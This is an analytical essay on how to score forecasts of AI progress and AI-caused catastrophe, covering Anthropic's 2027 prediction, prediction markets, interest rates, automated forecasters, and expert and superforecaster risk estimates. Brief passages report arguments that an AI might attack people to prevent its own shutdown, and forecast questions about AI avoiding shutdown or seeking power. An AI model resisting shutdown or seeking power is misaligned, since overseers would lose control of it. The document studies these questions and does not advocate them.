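Forecasts with much longer timelines are harder to test. Ege Erdil, for example, has no headline forecast close to resolving. Suppose, in a simple model, that one forecaster has a median of 20 years and another has a median of 3, and that each gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year if it hasn't already. That chance is 3.4% for the first forecaster and 20.6% for the second. Each year without AGI then favours the first by only about 1.2 to 1, so it would take about 15 such years to reach 20 to 1. If AGI arrived in the first year, that would favour the second by 6 to 1.

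Intermediate forecasts would provide evidence sooner. Erdil and Lifland disagree about what benchmarks show, and Naam's OpenAI data are more informative on that dispute than another benchmark record would be. Naam's data favour Erdil's side, while METR's findings at Anthropic favour Lifland's.

### Anthropic's prediction and Greenblatt's reply

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work on their own for days or weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

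Anthropic gave no probability. It wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but its submission said that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, which would be hard to prove wrong. Redwood Research's reply therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic meant about 50%. Ryan Greenblatt, who gave the reply's 6% estimate, said he would count the prediction as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not fully automate any of three things: AI research, scientific research that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs.

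Greenblatt also worked out what 2026 would have to look like for Anthropic to be right. He took the AI 2027 timeline and compressed it to 60% of its length:

| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering |
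| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research |

He expected a speed-up of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026. These checkpoints are useful because the two sides expected different results well before the deadline. He also said in advance that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15% if engineers were about 3 times as fast in June and AI usually completed tasks that take people several weeks.

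METR's report suggests that progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to raise the speed of progress to only 1.15 to 1.3 times normal in 2026, compared with the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues derive from the report. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers 10 times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%, or to 1.7 times its normal speed. By that estimate, Anthropic's engineers would be working at about 10 times their normal speed, which is between his September and December checkpoints for the company's prediction.

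That conversion is rough, and AI may have sped up progress by helping with other parts of research. At the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times its old rate, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which is what Greenblatt expected. Still, a reader who had accepted his 6% now has a good reason to raise it. His plan for updating suggests a figure nearer 15% than 50%, since even much faster engineering leaves a lot to automate by July 2027.

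If powerful AI arrives by then, the result will favour a 50% forecast over Greenblatt's 6% by 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour Greenblatt's forecast by 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1.

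## Prediction markets and automated forecasters

The olympiad bet was between two people with different probabilities, and a prediction market opens the same kind of bet to anyone with money. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 15 cents works as a forecast of 15%. A minority's influence on the price depends on how much money its members can and will stake.

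### How money weights beliefs

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, model traders who follow the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader who gives the event a probability p, above the market price m, spends this share of their money on the contract:

(p − m) / (1 − m).

A trader whose probability p for an event is below the market price m stakes (m − p) / m of their money on the event not happening. Traders on the two sides want the same number of contracts only when the price equals the average of all traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

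Suppose traders with 90% of the money give an event a 10% chance, and the rest give it 60%. The price is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. At that price, the minority stakes 53% of its money and the majority stakes a third. If the event happens, each dollar the minority started with becomes 0.60 / 0.15 = $4, and its share of the money rises from 10% to 40%. If the event doesn't happen, each of those dollars becomes 0.40 / 0.85 = 47 cents, and the minority's share falls to about 5%. If each group then gives a similar event the same chance as before, the new price is 30% if the first event happened and 12% if it didn't.

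These changes follow Bayes' rule exactly, with each trader's share of the money serving as the probability that the trader is right. Mennen wanted a panel to give more weight to members whose forecasts had fitted the evidence better, and a market does this without anyone having to score the forecasts.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that over any series of questions, however long, the market's total log score falls behind any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's starting share of the money. The limit is 2.3 for a trader who starts with 10% of the money and 6.9 for one who starts with 0.1%. The price therefore eventually does nearly as well per question as the best dissenter, but this can take many questions. If the majority says 10%, the minority says 30% and the minority is right, the minority's log score is better by an average of 0.154 per question. A minority that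 starts with a tenth of the money then needs about 14 questions to reach half of it, and one that starts with a thousandth needs about 45.

Many real traders stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Someone who stakes a quarter of it behaves exactly like a full Kelly trader who gives their own belief a quarter of the weight and the price three quarters. The price therefore depends on traders' confidence as well as their money. In the example, the price rises from 15% to 25% if the minority stakes the full amount and the majority only a quarter, and falls to 11% if the roles are reversed. A trader who defers completely to the price never trades, so the price gains nothing from what that trader knows.

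In a simulation of 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, money remained more evenly spread after 150 rounds than it would have been under Bayes' rule, and the price kept jumping after each result. Cautious staking lets a minority survive a run of bad luck, but it also leaves money with people who are wrong.

### Manski's objection

The economist Charles Manski objected in 2006 that a price need not be close to the traders' average belief. In his model, traders care only about expected profit, so each stakes everything on whichever side looks profitable. The price then equals the share of the money held by traders whose probability is above the price. If traders with 90% of the money put an event's probability at 1% and the rest put it at 11%, the price is 10%. If the minority moves to 99%, the price is still 10%, although the average belief has risen from 2% to about 11%.

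In Manski's model, a price m is compatible with any average belief between m² and 2m − m². For a price of 10%, that means anything from 1% to 19%.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that most people don't like to stake everything on one bet. If traders use Kelly staking, the price equals their wealth-weighted average belief, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that it stays fairly close to that average under several other plausible attitudes to risk. The gap between the price and the average grows when beliefs are widely spread or the price is near 0% or 100%. Their argument is a good defence of prices in an ordinary election market but a weaker one for many AI questions, where some traders think an event is almost certain and others think it is very unlikely.

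Even a price that equals traders' average belief doesn't show how much they disagree. A price of 15% could mean that everyone believes 15%, or that traders with nine tenths of the money believe 10% and the others believe 60%.

### Why the correction fails for catastrophe

In the trader example, the price improves because money moves to whoever was right. That can't happen with human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless to its owner, so someone who thinks extinction is 60% likely has no reason to buy it. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% can sell it without worrying about the payout, so the price should be near zero whatever the traders believe. A contract on a smaller catastrophe might still pay, but only if the exchange and the currency survive.

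Long waits can cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a contract settles in five years, the exchange pays no interest on stakes, and a safe bond pays 4% a year, which would turn $1 into $1.22. A trader who is certain that the event won't happen should bet against it only if the contract costs more than about 18 cents, because below that the bond earns more. A few enthusiasts could leave the price of an impossible event at 15 cents with nobody willing to correct it. Exchanges that pay interest on stakes avoid most of this problem.

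The correction also requires repeated questions. The minority in the earlier calculation needed about 14 similar questions to gain half the money, but an AI takeover can happen only once. Questions about benchmarks and revenue recur every year, and a trader could become rich by forecasting them well, but that skill may have little to do with judging whether advanced AI will escape human control.

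People can still bet on extinction if the pessimist gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation that the borrower never repays if the world ends. Ordinary long-term loans would also go unpaid in that case, so the much larger market for them might contain information about AI.

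### The argument from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Either belief, if enough investors held it, would make them save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the standard economic model,

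r = ρ + θg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the chance of extinction each year.

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and θ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, while a 5% yearly chance of extinction would instead raise it to 8%. Long-term real rates in the US were between 1% and 2% when the three wrote, so they concluded that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years. They supported the model with evidence that real rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth.

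Critics reply that believers have little reason to trade on their views. Someone who expects doom has to spend the profits before it comes, and someone who expects abundance would receive them when money matters least. Chow and colleagues answered that a believer could bet now that long-term bonds will fall, and profit as soon as other investors change their minds. But that might take many years, and holding the position costs money.

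Another criticism is that AI might make people save more. Workers who expect machines to take over their jobs would want to own shares and property before their wages disappear, and their saving would hold interest rates down.

The rate is also poorly suited to detecting a minority view. If all investors gave extinction a 50% chance within ten years, the model implies that the ten-year rate would be about 7 percentage points higher. If investors with a tenth of the wealth believed that and the rest saw no risk, the wealth-weighted average would be 5%, and the rate would rise by about half a point. The American ten-year real rate rose by roughly two and a half points in 2022, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect an imminent transformation, but almost no evidence about whether a well-informed minority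 does.

### Blending a forecaster with the price

Ordinary prediction markets settle often enough to test whether an outside forecast adds information to a price. Alur and colleagues ran the clearest test. Their automated system was less accurate than the market, but blending its forecasts with the market price, with a third of the weight on the system, improved the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.106. The investment firm Bridgewater, which built the system, reported these figures.

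The sample's 1,610 questions cover only 322 markets. Alur and colleagues used markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and asked about each one on five dates. The five forecasts about a market share one outcome, so they are not independent. If the gains from blending on any two of those dates had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would carry about as much information as 540 independent questions. All the markets also settled within seven weeks in spring 2025, so a single surprise in the news could have affected many of them.

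Leaks are a more serious worry. The system made its forecasts after the events had happened, using a search tool that was supposed to return only older pages. A page that had since been updated could reveal the result, making the system's forecast seem to add information that the market lacked. In an audit, Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. Because the system has a third of the weight in the blend, a fully revealed answer would cut the blend's squared error on that question by 56%, so about 8% of the questions would have to leak completely to produce the entire gain. With several searches per question, a 1.65% rate might affect that many questions, but few of the leaks would have fully revealed the answer. Leaks could therefore account for part of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

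A live test on 64 markets that closed in August 2025 ruled them out. The system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that the system was better.

The blending result also applies to bet sizing under the Kelly rule. Staking a third of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full Kelly amount on a forecast that puts a third of the weight on one's own view and the rest on the market price. If log scores followed the same order as the Brier scores, a trader who staked the full amount on the system's forecasts would have lost money on the 1,610 questions, while one who staked a third would have made money before fees. A dissenter with useful information can therefore lose money by giving it too much weight.

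Market prices can also improve an automated forecaster's predictions. On 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, the system scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better).

### Automated forecasters that lose to the price

Most automated forecasters do worse against markets. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) set off a dispute over what the benchmark's market questions measure, because most entrants can see a recent market price when they answer. A model that copies this price can score well without adding any information. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices.

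*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses the benchmark's public data to compare 527 entries with the market price. About 440 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the 527 tests. (The post gives 437 by one method and 442 by a supposedly stricter one, without explaining why the stricter count is higher.) An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. On the 57 questions that had settled, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100.

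ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50, they averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so when these models moved away from the price, they usually made the forecast worse.

Dominus's comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due (Brier score 0.077). The price in their instructions was ten days older and less accurate (0.084). The comparison also tests whether an entry beats the price, and Bridgewater's system would have failed that test on liquid markets while still improving the blend. Finding out how many of the 440 entries that lost to the price hold useful information would require fitting a weight for each and testing it on later questions.

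In Dominus's results, forecasters did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, which suggests looking there for minority forecasts that add information. Half of the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where a dissenter has little to correct.

### Whether crowds of language models contain minorities

Running a language model a thousand times is cheap, so in principle anyone could assemble a huge panel and look for informed dissenters in it. In Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, the panel had 2,368 members. Each was the same model, GPT-4o, with a different description of an economist to imitate. The simulated economists answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, and their answers hardly differed. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the forecasts in percentage points:

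| Forecast | Simulated economists | Human economists |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Economic growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

On most questions, at least half of the simulated panel gave exactly the same number in a typical round. Removing the descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy, which was about the same as the human panel's. The spread of the simulated panel's forecasts was a very misleading measure of uncertainty. For the years up to 2023, its long-term inflation forecasts missed by an average of 0.75 points, about 80 times their spread.

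Every simulated economist also received the same press release and the same economic data, so part of the uniformity comes from the design. Human economists read different things and use different models. Still, giving a language model a different persona evidently doesn't give it new information.

Other set-ups do produce disagreement, but it may reflect the question more than the forecasters. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026), a company's study of its own platform, examined 928 forecasts of asset returns, each averaged from seven investment approaches that all ran on Gemini models. The forecasts missed by an average of 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the seven agreed most, and by 21.1 in the quarter where they agreed least. But the errors from simply predicting no price change rose almost identically, from 9.9 to 21.2 points. The models disagreed about volatile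 assets, which are hard to forecast by any method. A reader could get the same warning from past price swings, and the disagreement doesn't show which of the seven forecasts to believe.

Models seem to benefit more from seeing the forecasts of different models than those of their own copies. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three models on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model gave a forecast, read the other two forecasts with their reasoning, and then forecast again. In groups that combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this improved the log score of the group's median by about 0.02, or 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve and may have got slightly worse.

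Discussion lets an outlying forecast influence even a median, because the reasons given for it can change the other two forecasts. That may be why only the mixed groups improved, since copies of the same model rarely give different reasons. But the evidence is thin. The improvement was statistically significant when all three models had the same background information (p = 0.017) but not when each had different information (p = 0.18). Schneider and Schramm didn't adjust for having run four tests, and a simple adjustment would require p below 0.0125, which neither result meets.

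The largest recent crowd of automated forecasters was the 173 bots that forecast 297 questions in a Metaculus tournament in early 2026. On 99 of these questions, Metaculus compared the bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. It combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, mostly by taking the median. This bot team scored −1.25 against the human team (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. A year earlier, the score was about −20. The humans did better on 64% of the questions, but the overall scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

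Metaculus then varied the size of the bot team. The best single bot scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but the results were too noisy to show which size was best. Teams of 30 or more were clearly worse, and including all 173 bots didn't help. Metaculus chose each team's members using one set of questions and scored them on another, so the result isn't due to picking winners in hindsight.

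Many of these bots presumably run on the same few models and read the same news, so the weaker ones make the same mistakes and pull the median towards them. The ten best bots made up only 6% of the crowd, and the median of all 173 lost much of the information in their forecasts. The best bots were not necessarily outliers on any particular question, and some may have beaten the rest through many small differences. Metaculus could identify them because the tournament had about 200 other settled questions on which to rank them, far more than most people who forecast AI have ever answered.

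## Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction that cannot yet be scored

Nobody can yet rank forecasters of human extinction by accuracy, as Metaculus did with its bots, because many of their forecasts run to 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasts of extinction also differ from one another by much larger factors than forecasts of benchmark scores do.

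### Superforecasters and experts in the XPT

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, an AI catastrophe meant that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
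| AI catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio is smaller for later deadlines, which suggests that part of the dispute is about when dangerous AI will arrive. The groups differ less about whether an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe, both for 2100, gives an 18% chance for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, though this ratio is only a rough guide to what any individual thinks.

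The superforecasters did not dismiss AI compared with other dangers. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI one (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Many of the teams' written arguments concerned the last steps to extinction. Doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would gain little by pursuing them, and that people would fight back. Others answered that an AI might attack first to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources that people need to survive, and that it might need to succeed only once. Benchmark results have little bearing on most of these points.

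Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's forecast on either side, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. Participants weighing the evidence impartially should have moved closer together, because an able opponent's disagreement is itself evidence. Karger and colleagues think the result makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

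That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will look fairly ordinary until it becomes far more capable than people. Someone with that belief should make unremarkable short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The XPT's AI experts were a small group, and only about 30 of them answered these questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%.

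AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Grace and her colleagues found that 38% to 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

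The mean is so far above the median because a minority of respondents gave much higher answers than the rest. Suppose that, in the 2024 round, the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the quarter who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 13%. The top 26% must have averaged about 52% to produce the overall mean of 18.2%. Their answers would account for nearly three quarters of the mean, but the median would be the same if they had all answered 25%.

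These figures don't conflict with the XPT's as much as they seem to. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes a permanent loss of human power without mass death. Wording also has large effects in these surveys. Portfolio reports that the researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Since their answers to two similar questions differed by 56 years, their views on the probability of extinction may not be very firm either.

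It is also unclear whom the surveys represent. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got answers from about 10% and analyzed 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it used to build its list. Self-selection can greatly affect such averages. The audience at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk* gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question beforehand.

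*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the estimates that company researchers gave in September 2026, around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not coordinate a slowdown.

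Averaging these three forecasts would be meaningless because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. They also come from people who chose to speak, and colleagues who think the risk is 0.1% had less reason to say so. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% risk within a decade "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

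Asking language models doesn't solve these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers'. The human mean of 18.3% lies above that range. The models have presumably read many of the same published estimates, so their agreement adds little to those estimates, and their range excludes both the people who say 50% and those who say 0.01%.

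### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe?

The XPT offers the most direct test of whether a forecaster's record can settle the dispute. After 38 of its questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on them with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy on these questions gave readers no reason to trust either the higher or the lower risk estimates more.

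With 169 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a measured correlation of exactly zero has a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.15. That interval rules out a strong link between a participant's score on these questions and their view of AI risk.

It rules out less about the link with underlying skill, because luck affects the scores. If luck caused half the variation in scores, a correlation of 0.15 with the score would imply one of about 0.21 with skill. If luck caused four fifths, the implied correlation would be about 0.34. Luck could easily matter that much here, because by the formula for related questions given earlier, 38 questions whose relative scores have a correlation of only 0.1 are as informative as about eight independent ones.

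But even a hidden link of that kind would not explain much of the disagreement. If participants' risk estimates typically differ by a factor of ten, and the correlation with skill is 0.2, someone two standard deviations more skilled than average would give an estimate that differs from the average person's by a factor of about 2.5. The medians of the two groups differ by much more, a factor of eight.

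A single score for all 38 questions is also limited because it mixes the domain experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks with their worse forecasts of climate technology. A test on AI questions alone might have favoured people who worry about AI, but it would have relied on a few benchmarks that all depended on the same advances in language models.

Even a strong correlation would not have shown that people who forecast benchmark scores well can also judge whether an AI would try to kill everyone, and whether it could. The null result mainly weakens the popular arguments that the superforecasters' 0.38% is more credible because they have better records, and that the domain experts' 3% is more credible because they saw AI progress coming sooner. A reader who found both groups equally credible before the questions resolved has little reason to favor either one now.

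### Better predictors of other people gave lower risks

The tournament also produced a weaker kind of record. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, and in both groups the people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The table compares the median forecasts of the best fifth with those of everyone in the group:

| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters, all | Superforecasters, best fifth | Domain experts, all | Domain experts, best fifth |
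|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting others are also more accurate in general, that is a reason to move towards the lower figures. Hadshar cites evidence that they are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts for 2100.

Familiarity could instead explain why the superforecasters scored better than the experts. They were better only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. An expert who shared their outlook could also have predicted their answers well by assuming they would match the expert's own. The best-scoring fifth of the experts was only five people,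 and their 0.24% forecast for extinction is much closer to the superforecasters' median than to the other experts' median.

Another finding from the tournament counts somewhat against the most worried participants. Informed minorities should expect to be outnumbered, but Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how much risk others would see. If these overestimates raised the panel's average guess about others' forecasts above its own average forecast, the pivoting model would lower the estimate. But the model assumes that people judge the public view correctly, and these participants may just have had many friends who shared their concern.

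The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for others. A participant's estimate for AI may therefore also partly reflect how readily that person believes in disasters of any kind, and to that extent it adds no information about AI.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on questions that might settle their dispute. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven concerned participants, all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the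 project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release, a change that came from outside the project and not from the sceptics' arguments.

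Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. They started from different comparisons. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid end to humanity is unlikely. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, including large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics thought were an unreliable guide to the future.

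The participants then looked for short-term cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities to act on their own, including avoiding being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, knowing the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, about 5%.

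An example from the study shows why even a good question is expected to improve a forecast so little. A concerned participant starts with a 25% forecast of catastrophe and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their forecast falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, which is much more likely, the forecast rises slightly, to 29.7%. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would improve this person's expected log score by 0.56, whereas knowing whether the event happens would improve it by 0.03, about 5% as much.

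In another example, a sceptic starts at 1% and considers an event that would raise the forecast to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Moving from 1% to 3.4% means the sceptic has accepted strong evidence, but it closes only 2.4 points of a gap of more than 20 points.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks this is mostly because a change of mind among people they trust would suggest that those people had learned something important. This evidence is still circular, since the peers may be waiting for each other to change their minds.

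The groups' forecasts were much closer when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and counted outcomes besides extinction, such as the loss of half the human population or very low average well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

The sceptics' two answers are consistent only if they expect the danger to come later or in other forms. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 0.12% by 2100 would reach about 1.5% in a thousand years. Many of them did expect AI to become immensely powerful eventually. If both questions had covered the same outcomes, the medians would imply that a world that survived to 2100 had a 25% chance of disaster afterwards according to the concerned group, and about 30% according to the sceptics. Almost all of their disagreement would then be about this century. Because the Institute lengthened the period and widened the outcomes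 together, these figures don't show how much each change raised the forecasts.

### Why waiting teaches slowly

Readers might hope that time will show who was right. It will, but very slowly if the outcome is simply that nothing happens.

Suppose one forecaster believes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, close to the 10% per decade that Hinton called not unreasonable, and another believes that the yearly risk is 0.1%. A reader gives the two views equal odds. The chance of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, on the first forecaster's view and 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, on the second's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the yearly risk is 1% falls to

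0.904 / (0.904 + 0.990) = 47.7%.

A reader who starts at 50–50 between the two figures would give the higher one a probability of about 48% after a decade without a catastrophe, 39% after 50 years and 29% after 100. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure would take about 330 years.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. Most people who fear advanced AI think the danger will be small until AI surpasses humans and large afterwards, so years without a catastrophe before that point are even weaker evidence. The median domain expert in the XPT gave a 99.98% chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 99.9999%, so humanity's survival to 2030 would be almost no evidence for either group.

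Alarming short-term forecasts are easier to test. Williams gives a 70% chance within three years, and if those years passed without the event, the result would favor a forecast near zero over his by about 3.3 to 1. But his forecast is conditional, so regulation or a coordinated slowdown would leave it untested.

### Conditional questions and early warnings

Since outcomes arrive too slowly, researchers ask instead how forecasts would change if some earlier event happened. This splits a disagreement into parts. In a survey after the XPT, participants gave the probability of human extinction on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070, with AGI meaning cheap systems that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as much:

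| Forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The ratio falls a little when both groups assume AGI, and much more when the forecasts also cover another century. This again suggests that timing explains a good part of the dispute. The evidence is rough because only some participants answered this survey and its wording was looser than the tournament's.

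In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for events that would change people's minds. They asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk what could change their forecasts of extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

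These estimates give each question a value of information, which is how far the forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. An event that would change everything scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues express the result as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction, and they compared some of the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites:

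| Question | Source | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, movement or votes | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Forecasting site | 0.27% |
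| Limits on computing power | Forecasting site | 0.13% |

Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). A forecaster who follows only the popular questions is therefore tracking events that would hardly change their view of extinction risk. This could partly explain the null result in the XPT, where most of the settled questions were not chosen to test views on long-run risk.

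Still, the highest value in the table is about 6%. These superforecasters would learn most from a disaster in which AI had already killed many people, so this warning would come late.

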